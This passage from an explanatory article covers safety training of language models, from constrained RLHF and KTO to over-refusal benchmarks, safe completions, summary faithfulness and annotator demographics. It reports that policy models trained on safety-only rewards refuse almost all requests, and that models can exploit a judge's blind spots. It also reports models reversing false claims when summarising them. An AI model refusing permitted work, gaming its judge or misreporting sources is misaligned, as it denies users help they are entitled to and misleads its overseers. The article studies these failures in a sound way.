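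A likely explanation is that the ranking gives the policy model a direction in which to improve. A good classifier assigns both rice answers a probability near 1, so changing "two months" to "two weeks" brings almost no extra reward. Dai and colleagues also tried a safety classifier's raw scores, which don't flatten out near 1, and harmlessness again improved much less than with the full cost model. The rankings seem to have helped even though annotators often disagreed about which answer was more harmful.

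These results are now mainly of historical interest. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, so it was easy to beat, and all the win rates came from one automated evaluator. Still, the results show that combining acceptability labels with comparisons can work better than using labels alone.

### Stronger guarantees

Safe RLHF aims for an average cost below the limit but doesn't check that the finished model achieves it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test. First they trained under a deliberately pessimistic limit, adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. Then they scored the trained model's answers to prompts held back from training and released it only if

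$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \le 0$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the $m$ test answers, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their costs, and $t$ depends on the risk the developer accepts (about 1.28 for a 10% risk). Suppose the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4. With 4,000 answers, the left side is −0.02 and the model passes. With 1,000 answers, it is 0.06 and the algorithm returns no model, because there is too little evidence.

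The chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is over the limit is at most 10% if three assumptions hold. The answers must be independent, and their average must be roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable in a large sample. Users must also send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which is much less certain. Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials with a small model. This supports the claim, because if the true failure rate were above 10%, 30 trials would all succeed less than about 4% of the time.

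However, the guarantee covers the cost model's scores, not harm itself. If annotators mislabelled a kind of answer and the cost model learned the mistake, passing the test shows with high confidence only that the policy model meets the mistaken standard. An average cost below zero also has no fixed meaning without acceptability labels. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the sign term and trained the cost model on comparisons alone, so subtracting 5 from every cost would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a failing model into a passing one.

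Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, made the opposite choice and trained the cost model only on labels. People marked 2,500 prompt-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. The standard was strict, since any answer with information that could assist misuse counted as unsafe whatever the user's intent. Their cost model outputs a probability between 0 and 1, and the training objective is

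$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\, 0\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds a chosen threshold, and $\lambda$ stays fixed. Once the average is under the threshold the penalty vanishes, so the policy model gains nothing from becoming more cautious still.

Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ keeps the excess cost below any chosen amount $\varepsilon$. When rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a policy that breaks the limit can gain at most $R_{\max}$ in reward over one that obeys it. If it is the best policy, its penalty can't exceed that gain, so the excess is at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. For rewards up to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 100 is enough. If rewards can also fall to $-R_{\max}$, this argument requires doubling $\lambda$.

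The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training may not reach. In practice, the researchers used a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by experiment. The limit also still applies to an average. In the example with A and B, any fixed weight above 0.4 leads to the same policy as Safe RLHF, which produces A 40% of the time. Pandit and colleagues considered a limit on each answer but rejected it because training would then focus on the worst violation.

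They dropped the ranking term because they think it can overwhelm the labels. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, and a safe answer may end up with a positive cost because it keeps losing to even safer ones. This criticism seems too strong for the loss in Safe RLHF, which includes two sign terms for every comparison. Costs of −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10 for five safe answers would satisfy all the labels and all the comparisons. A cost model that can't fit every noisy ranking might still give a safe answer a positive cost.

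The researchers' test results show that something was wrong with the older cost model. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, it passed only 94, while the new one passed 786. Human experts judged about 91% of the answers each model passed to be safe. In one example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, the answer suggests calling a locksmith, and the old model marks it unsafe. The researchers attribute this to sensitivity to keywords, but a misplaced zero line would explain the figures about as well. The new model had an advantage on these prompts because they came from the researchers' own test set, but it also did far better than the old one on XSTest.

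The new cost model also makes mistakes. It passed 898 answers from the policy model trained on its scores, and the experts found 56 of them (6%) unsafe. A guarantee based on the cost model's scores can't rule out such answers, however large the penalty.

### Training on labelled answers directly

A developer can also skip reinforcement learning and adjust the policy model on stored answers. The best-known method that uses comparisons is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but each acceptability label usually applies to a single answer.

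Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer $y$:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

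Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The value of an answer depends on its label:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is acceptable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is unacceptable}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda_D - v$ over acceptable answers and $\lambda_U - v$ over unacceptable ones. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the policy model's own answers, so an answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than the average for those answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off.

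Suppose $\beta = 1$, both weights are 1 and $z_0 = 0$. Before training, $r = 0$ and every answer has a loss of 1/2. If the policy model becomes twice as likely to write an answer, $r = \log 2$, and the loss falls to 1/3 if the answer is acceptable or rises to 2/3 if it isn't. Both rice answers are unacceptable, so KTO makes both less likely, whereas DPO would only widen the gap between them.

KTO's curve is flat at both ends, so an answer marked acceptable has little further effect on training once the policy model has become much less likely to write it. This limits the damage if the label is wrong, but it can also keep the model from learning a difficult answer that was labelled correctly.

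Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made KTO's data by splitting each comparison into one "desirable" and one "undesirable" answer. This surprised them because splitting the pairs discards information. They also trained models with a reward of +1 or −1 for each answer, using a version of the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm that works on stored data. This method did as well as DPO for every model except the largest.

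An answer that won a comparison isn't necessarily acceptable, so these experiments don't fully test KTO on acceptability labels. KTO still matched DPO after the researchers removed up to 90% of the desirable examples. A developer improving a modern chatbot usually has the opposite imbalance, with many acceptable answers and few unacceptable ones. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for either.

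KTO was still in use in 2025 and 2026, often where pairs are hard to get. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, applied it to a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing one word after another. Such a model can't compute an answer's exact probability, and estimating it takes a lot of computation, so it helps that KTO needs one answer per example where DPO needs two. An automated judge preferred the trained model to the original about 66% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another. When the researchers removed either desirable or undesirable examples, they found that the desirable ones contributed more. They say signals from safety filters would be suitable training data, though their own experiments used general preference data.

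*GuardPaint* (2026) comes closer to replacing human feedback. It describes a system that repaints unsafe parts of generated images and uses an automated auditor to mark each result safe or unsafe. KTO can train on these marks without further labeling. The developers initially chose KTO because it can weight the two kinds of error differently, and they considered a missed violation far worse than a needless repair. *LASA* (2026) adapts the KTO loss to safety training for language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

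KTO doesn't always do best when pairs are available. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF with KTO, DPO and IPO, another method based on comparisons. They also tried each method on new data, made by sampling answers from the policy model and having a judge sort them. These are the average shares of unsafe answers on three sets of test prompts, according to two automated judges (lower is better):

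| Method | Original dataset | Policy model's own answers, sorted by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| IPO | 28.6% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 25.7% | 22.8% |

Training the model to imitate answers from the dataset gave 28.0%, and KTO on the original data did no better. All three methods improved when the judge sorted the policy model's own answers, presumably because the training then corrected mistakes that this model makes. In this experiment, the source of the answers mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

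### Keeping only the answers that pass

Filtering needs the least new machinery. The policy model writes answers, the judge discards the unacceptable ones, and the policy model learns to imitate the rest. If $K$ is the set of answers that pass, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(x,y)\in K}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

DeepSeek included a filtering stage of this general kind, called *rejection sampling*, between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning.

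A wrong flag does less damage in a filter than in a reward, because it only removes a good answer and doesn't teach the policy model to avoid it. As a filter, the judge from the earlier example of 10,000 answers would cut the unacceptable share from 2% to 0.2%, even though most of its flags are wrong. The good answers it discards are easy to replace, but the replacements may differ in kind, so the policy model may be trained on too few careful replies to awkward questions.

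Training the policy model to imitate only the answers that pass the filter doesn't show it what to avoid, because the filter discards the bad answers. The filter also can't supply a good answer to a prompt if the policy model writes only bad ones.

The best-of-N selection that developers use to test judges can also improve a model's answers. With $s$ as the judge's score, the selected answer is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N} s(x, y_i)$$

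The developer can show $y^*$ to the user or collect many such answers for training. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, a group of ten will contain at least one acceptable answer 99.9% of the time, but only 40% of the time if the chance is 5%. Selecting answers for users requires generating and scoring $N$ answers to every question, whereas training on the selected answers adds no computation when the finished model runs.

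Deng and colleagues tried both uses with a judge that needs very little computation. It is a set of simple classifiers, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, that take the policy model's internal activations as input. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, best-of-N selection reduced the share of unsafe answers from 41.1% to 25.1% without changing the model. Training on answers the judge had sorted, with a version of DPO that gives doubtful pairs less weight, reduced it to 21.4%. Generating and judging new answers throughout training with a full-sized reward model reduced it to 17.1%, but took about 300 times as much computation.

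Selection helped the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 much less, lowering its share of unsafe answers from 38.4% to 36.3%. More than 60% of that model's ordinary answers were safe, so most groups should have contained a safe one. Either the judge often failed to pick it, or the unsafe answers were concentrated on prompts where the model almost never wrote anything safe. Training the same model on the sorted answers lowered the unsafe share to 24.6%, slightly below the 25.0% from training it to imitate the original dataset.

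## Checking the trained model for needless refusals and shortcuts

A refusal passes almost any labelling standard that lists only what an answer must not contain. If training rewards only acceptability, the policy model can get nearly the full reward by refusing every request, and its safety scores will be high.

### Rewarding safety alone

The Qwen Team measured how far this can go in an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The team used one of its own judges to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters that can either write out its reasoning first ("thinking" mode) or answer at once. The training prompts were all harmful requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each, and the team kept only the prompts that had produced both safe and unsafe answers, because the training algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

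The first reward depended only on the judge:

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ and } y \text{ are both safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $t$ the written reasoning and $y$ the final answer. A verdict of "controversial" counted as not safe.

Suppose a useful answer to some prompt would pass 90% of the time, giving it an expected reward of 0.9. A refusal always passes, so its expected reward is 1. Because nothing in the reward favours helping, even this small difference keeps moving the policy model towards refusal during training.

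The second reward added a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model, WorldPM, and a penalty for refusing:

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\; h(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\; h(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal}\\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the useful answer has a helpfulness score of 2, its expected reward is now $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 0.8$, while a refusal earns −5 at best. Helping has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of passing the judge is above 5/12, or about 42%. Even an answer that fails half the time has an expected reward of −4. Because every training prompt was harmful, the penalty also applied to reasonable refusals. The policy model earns the most reward by giving a reply that the judge classifies as neither unsafe nor a refusal, such as a warning followed by a legal alternative.

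These are the results in non-thinking mode, with safety rates from two judges that took no part in the training:

| Model | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Trained on the judge alone | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Trained on the combined reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Thinking mode gave the same pattern, with refusal rates of 95.2% for the judge-only reward and 6.2% for the combined one.

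The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but the team reports only one refusal rate per model, 96.6% for the judge-only model and 5.3% for the model with the combined reward. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 210, so the rates probably cover all 2,210 prompts. In that case, the judge-only model answered only about 75 prompts and must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. The model with the combined reward refused about 117 prompts, which could all have been harmful or could have included more than half of the harmless ones. A developer needs separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts to tell which.

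### When two judges disagree

If the team had used only WildGuard, the problem would have looked almost solved with the combined reward. WildGuard classified 98.1% of answers as safe and 1.9% as unsafe, but the other judge classified 86.5% as safe and 13.5% as unsafe, about seven times as many unsafe answers.

Some of the gap comes from a difference in strictness, because Qwen3-235B flagged 52.5% of the original model's answers and WildGuard flagged only 35.3%. At those rates, WildGuard could have flagged at most two-thirds of the answers that Qwen3-235B did. But after training, it could have flagged at most one in seven.

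This would be expected if the remaining violations were mostly of a kind that WildGuard misses. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 2,000 answers are unacceptable. A judge catches 90% of the 800 that contain explicit instructions and 10% of the 200 that hide bad advice in friendly prose, so it flags 740 answers. Training against this judge then cuts the answers with explicit instructions to 40 but leaves the other 200. The judge now flags only 56 answers, so the measured safety rate is 97%, while the true rate is 88%. The judge's recall has fallen from 74% to 23%, although the judge hasn't changed.

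So far the policy model has only stopped making the mistakes that the judge detects. If the answers the judge misses also score well for helpfulness, further training will make them more common, and the policy model will be exploiting the judge's errors. A second judge can reveal this only if it doesn't miss the same answers. The Qwen Team sensibly tested with WildGuard instead of Qwen3Guard, but WildGuard may have had similar weaknesses.

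A more innocent explanation is that the disputed answers were borderline and Qwen3-235B judged them too strictly. The team reports no human labels on these answers, so the experiment can't show which safety rate is more accurate. Close agreement between judges doesn't prove that a model is good either. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the model that refused nearly everything, because refusals are easy to judge.

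### Tests of needless refusal

Over-refusal usually starts when a harmless request superficially resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the question "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program, to show how a safety-trained model can react to the word "kill". *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports stranger refusals by a model called SafeLM. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and declined to design a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it wouldn't assist with children's products.

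The first dedicated test was XSTest, from 2023. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes its 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories, and OR-Bench's expansion of the idea to 80,000 prompts a year later. XSTest is now too easy to separate leading models. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent several public test sets to six models and counted a refusal only when two judges from other companies agreed. These are the shares of prompts that each model refused:

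| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |

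This is a single-author preprint with one answer per prompt, but the differences between the tests are large. People who build the newer sets look for prompts that provoke refusals, so a 30% refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard doesn't mean that ordinary users are refused that often. Some refusals may also be right under a stricter standard than the test makers used.

The table leaves out requests that a company's filter stopped before the model could finish an answer. A filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Counting those as refusals moves Opus 5 from the fewest on that test to the third most. A user sees a refusal either way, but retraining the policy model won't fix the filter.

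The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across all the test sets, a search for standard refusal phrases found a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, whose refusals are more conversational, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead uses a model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal.

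A model that refuses nothing may still be unhelpful. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Llama 2 refused 19.5% of 200 harmless prompts, but only 68.5% of its replies counted as useful, meaning that GPT-5.1 gave them at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. The other 12% were neither refusals nor good answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) calls this kind of failure "pseudo-compliance" and detects it by using a stricter judge for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. Without such a check, penalizing refusals could teach a policy model to give unhelpful answers that aren't worded as refusals.

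In Jordan's table, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This doesn't show that safety requires needless refusals, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured unsafe answers directly in 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation with needless refusals ($r = -0.03$). With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, but individual models show that both rates can be low or both can be high. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, a model for Hindi, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

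Their two judges largely agreed about needless refusals but disagreed substantially about which answers were harmful, as the judges of Qwen3-4B did. Average refusal rates also hid uneven treatment of users. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

A single number can combine refusals on the two kinds of prompts if it penalises indiscriminate refusal. Weidener and colleagues used Youden's $J$:

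$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{should refuse}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{should answer})$$

A model that refuses everything gets a $J$ of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Across nineteen models, refusal rates on the same protein-design prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the best $J$, 0.79, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. A partial but safe answer still counts as a failure to refuse, and half of the 18 frontier models in the study gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest requests.

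Models that take other kinds of input need their own tests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found average refusal rates on harmless spoken requests as high as 66% for Gemini 2.5 and 49% for Qwen3-Omni.

### Safe completions

OpenAI tried to make partial help the goal of training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described the method in August 2025 and said that OpenAI had used it for GPT-5. Its earlier training had taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which works badly when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose. The new method judges the answer instead. The reward for answer $i$ is

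$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where $h_i$ is helpfulness and $s_i$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. A serious violation has $s_i = 0$, a borderline one falls in between, and an answer that follows the policy has $s_i = 1$. An answer can earn a high $h_i$ by doing what the user asked or, if the policy forbids that, by explaining why and offering a useful alternative.

Take the locked shed under the strict standard, with invented scores:

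| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Advice to call a locksmith | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A vague description of how the lock could be opened | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Detailed instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The locksmith answer scores highest. In Safe RLHF, which subtracts a weighted cost, enough helpfulness can outweigh a serious violation, but here no amount of helpfulness can raise the last answer's score above zero. The protection is weaker for borderline answers. If the best permitted advice scored only 0.3 for helpfulness, the vague description would score highest.

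Before this reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained the model to imitate examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal with suggestions. It also rewrote its standard for illicit behaviour, which now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier rather than on whether the prompt seeks advice on wrongdoing. For example, a broad overview of how cars get stolen is now acceptable, but an operational guide isn't. A user who states a harmful aim should still get a refusal.

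Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The first was a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training. The second compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, but these models also differed in many other ways. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times.

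In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness, rated on a four-point scale, rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly of low severity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

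People also compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each pair. They judged safety for themselves, without OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Safe answers | More helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

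Safe completions cut the share of answers in the worst safety category by a third in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5's share was half of o3's. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 biology-related prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The human results and the controlled experiment make this good evidence that the method works, but all of it comes from OpenAI. The automated helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so the large gain on malicious requests partly reflects training for the behaviour that the scale rewards. The researchers also reported how helpful the models were on harmless requests, but not how often the models refused them. Jordan's tests help to fill that gap. If GPT-5 mini had the same safety training as GPT-5, its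 25.9% refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard shows that the training left many needless refusals in place.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025), the one direct outside assessment, tested models that read images. The GPT-5 family gave safe completions more often than any other, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The paper concluded that larger models still mostly either complied or refused. Since the prompts combined text with images, the figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's results for text.

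A suggested alternative can itself be harmful. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures "leakage", the share of offered alternatives that are unsafe. If 80% of replies offer an alternative and 10% of those alternatives are unsafe, only 72% of replies offer a safe one, so counting every alternative as a success would overstate the success rate.

### Effects on ordinary tasks

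Training on safety verdicts can also change how a model handles tasks unrelated to safety, so the Qwen Team tested general conversation, mathematics, programming and science. In thinking mode, the combined reward raised Qwen3-4B's win rate in conversation from 13.7% to 16.6%, but lowered its mathematics score by about two points and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%. The judge-only reward lowered the GPQA score to 53.1%. The team concluded that the model kept its general ability, which is fair for non-thinking mode, where no score fell by more than about a point. The GPQA test is worth repeating, since a difference of a few points on a small test can be chance.

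A less visible side effect is that the model may misstate a source's false claims instead of reporting them accurately. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a leaflet that claims honey cures hay fever. The model should report the claim and may add that it is false, but it might instead write that the leaflet found honey *doesn't* cure hay fever. An automated judge that checks for misinformation would pass that summary, and no refusal test would catch the error.

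Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested models for this kind of error. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Their measure was

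$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{faithful summaries}_{\text{agreeing}} - \text{faithful summaries}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

with both terms as percentages. All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The largest belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones.

The researchers used the open Tulu 3 models to track the problem through training. On documents about health, science and social bias, the 70-billion-parameter version was faithful to 90.9% of conflicting documents after learning from example answers. After training on comparisons with DPO, it was faithful to only 36.3%, and in 46.9% of cases it silently reversed the claim. The researchers suggest that the comparisons had marked faithful summaries of false claims as the worse answers. When they rebuilt the pairs in their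 own training run to mark the faithful summary as the better answer, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

It is less clear that safety training is the main cause. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety data from training, faithfulness on the safety-related documents rose by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2. Much of the gap came from documents with false facts or wrong mathematics, where models seem to correct the text from their own knowledge. The researchers also say their experiments can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the data it used.

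The documents were also unusual because each presented its claim as the result of a large institutional study. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but nearly always because they hedged, for example by writing that the post "claims" something. Many readers would call that a fair summary. Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim outright. Models do silently reverse claims under test conditions, but they probably do so rarely with informal text like these posts.

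### A checking procedure

A developer can catch most of these problems with a modest amount of human work:

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the judge nor the policy model will train on. Include several hundred requests that the standard allows, some from ordinary users and some that merely sound harmful, and save the original model's answers to all of them.
2. After training, collect new answers and score them with both the training judge and an independent one. The second judge should come from different developers and training data, and should already have done well on a human-labelled reference set.
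3. Have people label a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of those that both passed, without showing them the verdicts. Unacceptable answers may be rare, so the second sample has to be large. If people find none in 300 answers, the true rate among passed answers is probably below 1%.
4. Have people sort the replies to the allowed requests into useful answers, partial answers and refusals, and count blocks by a separate filter on their own. With 500 requests and a refusal rate of 5%, the margin of error is about two points either way.
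5. Repeat the tests of ordinary skills, and ask for summaries of a few documents that contain false claims.

If people reject many answers that the training judge passed, the developer can add those answers to the judge's training data, retrain the judge and train the policy again. The next check needs new labelled answers, because the judge was trained on the old ones.

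## Finding out whose judgement the labels carry

A model that passes every check on refusals and shortcuts still applies somebody's idea of an acceptable answer, and few datasets record whose idea it is. The label depends on decisions about what the written rules forbid, who applies them, and how the project merges conflicting labels.

The rules are the easiest to inspect, because anyone can read them if the developer publishes them. The strict and permissive standards for the locked shed gave opposite labels to the same instructions, and different annotators wouldn't have changed that.

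Annotators have the most influence where the rules are vague or don't cover a case. The OpenAI raters who favoured answers with a US suicide hotline number gave the labels an American slant, probably without meaning to. Ji and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in BeaverTails. Its annotators had much the same cultural background, but developers anywhere can train a judge on their labels.

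### How a majority label hides a minority

Merging can favour one group even if the rules are clear and every annotator is careful. Suppose 100 raters judge the same answer. Seventy belong to one group, of whom 20% object to the answer, and thirty belong to another, of whom 80% object. The number of objections is

$$0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 30 = 14 + 24 = 38$$

The majority label is therefore "acceptable", by 62 votes to 38, although four out of five people in the smaller group reject the answer. An answer that nobody minded would get the same label. If the two groups had been the same size, the vote would have been tied, so the label depends on how many people the project recruited from each group.

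Few projects collect 100 labels per answer. If a project chose three raters at random from this population, at least two of the three would object about 32% of the time, so the label would depend on which raters it happened to choose.

A project that recruited only from the larger group would avoid this uncertainty, but its labels would leave out the smaller group's judgement. Its agreement statistics would also look better, because two raters from the larger group agree 68% of the time, while two from the mixed population agree 53% of the time. A developer who chooses annotators for their high agreement may therefore end up with people who think alike.

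### Studies of who objects to what

The direct way to find out how much real groups disagree is to give many people of known background the same answers to judge under the same rules. DICES, a 2023 dataset, did this with conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data, describes 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, who judged the last reply in each of 990 conversations. Each question got about 72 responses. In one conversation, the user says all is well, and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it. Raters had to say whether that reply was unsafe for any reason.

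The DICES raters disagreed a great deal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.24 for DICES data with 123 ratings per item. But the raters' demographics predicted their ratings only weakly, and most of the disagreement was between individuals, including people from the same group.

Two other early projects covered more countries but are harder to interpret. In PRISM, about 1,300 people rated their own conversations with chatbots. No two people rated the same conversation, so a difference between countries may come from what people talked about. NLPositionality asked people online whether 299 texts were hate speech, and about 18 people rated each text. It concluded that existing datasets and models best matched the views of Western, white and college-educated people. However, *Quantifying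 the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports that 97% of the raters on the hate-speech task came from a single cultural zone. That leaves very few raters from other zones to compare them with.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a successor to DICES from Google DeepMind, recruited its raters more systematically, though it tested images. Its 637 raters fell into 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Roughly 20 to 30 raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model had made from it. They scored harm from 1 to 5, once as they saw it themselves and once as they thought others would see it.

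The differences between groups were statistically clear but small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap was between Black and white raters, at 0.57, and the gap between the youngest and oldest raters was 0.503. All of these gaps narrowed when raters estimated how harmful others would find the image. The two groups in the 100-rater example differ far more, with a gap of 0.80 on the same measure if ties count as half. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which trained raters were split, so the gaps on ordinary material are probably even smaller.

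But an average can hide large gaps on particular images. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, they found 24 to 28 such images per group among the 450 pairs that concerned bias, or about 6%. A project with no raters from these groups would probably have marked those images safe.

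Each of the three existing checks had also missed many of the bias cases that the new raters found harmful. Those checks were earlier raters trained in safety policy, who flagged 24% of the images by majority vote, and two automated judges, which flagged 25% and 34%. The gap could come from the trained raters' backgrounds, which nobody had recorded, but Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that it could equally come from the policy those raters were applying. Their experiment can't separate the two effects.

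Saakyan and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the image study, then looked for the same effect across many datasets. Their search produced 1,062 candidate records, and only eight datasets reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. For each dataset they fitted a model of this kind:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the harm rating that rater $i$ gives to item $j$, $\beta_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how strict the rater generally is, $v_j$ is how harmful the item seems to raters overall, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. They then added each rater's *cultural zone*, a group of countries whose people gave similar answers to the World Values Survey, and measured how much of the variation in strictness it accounted for.

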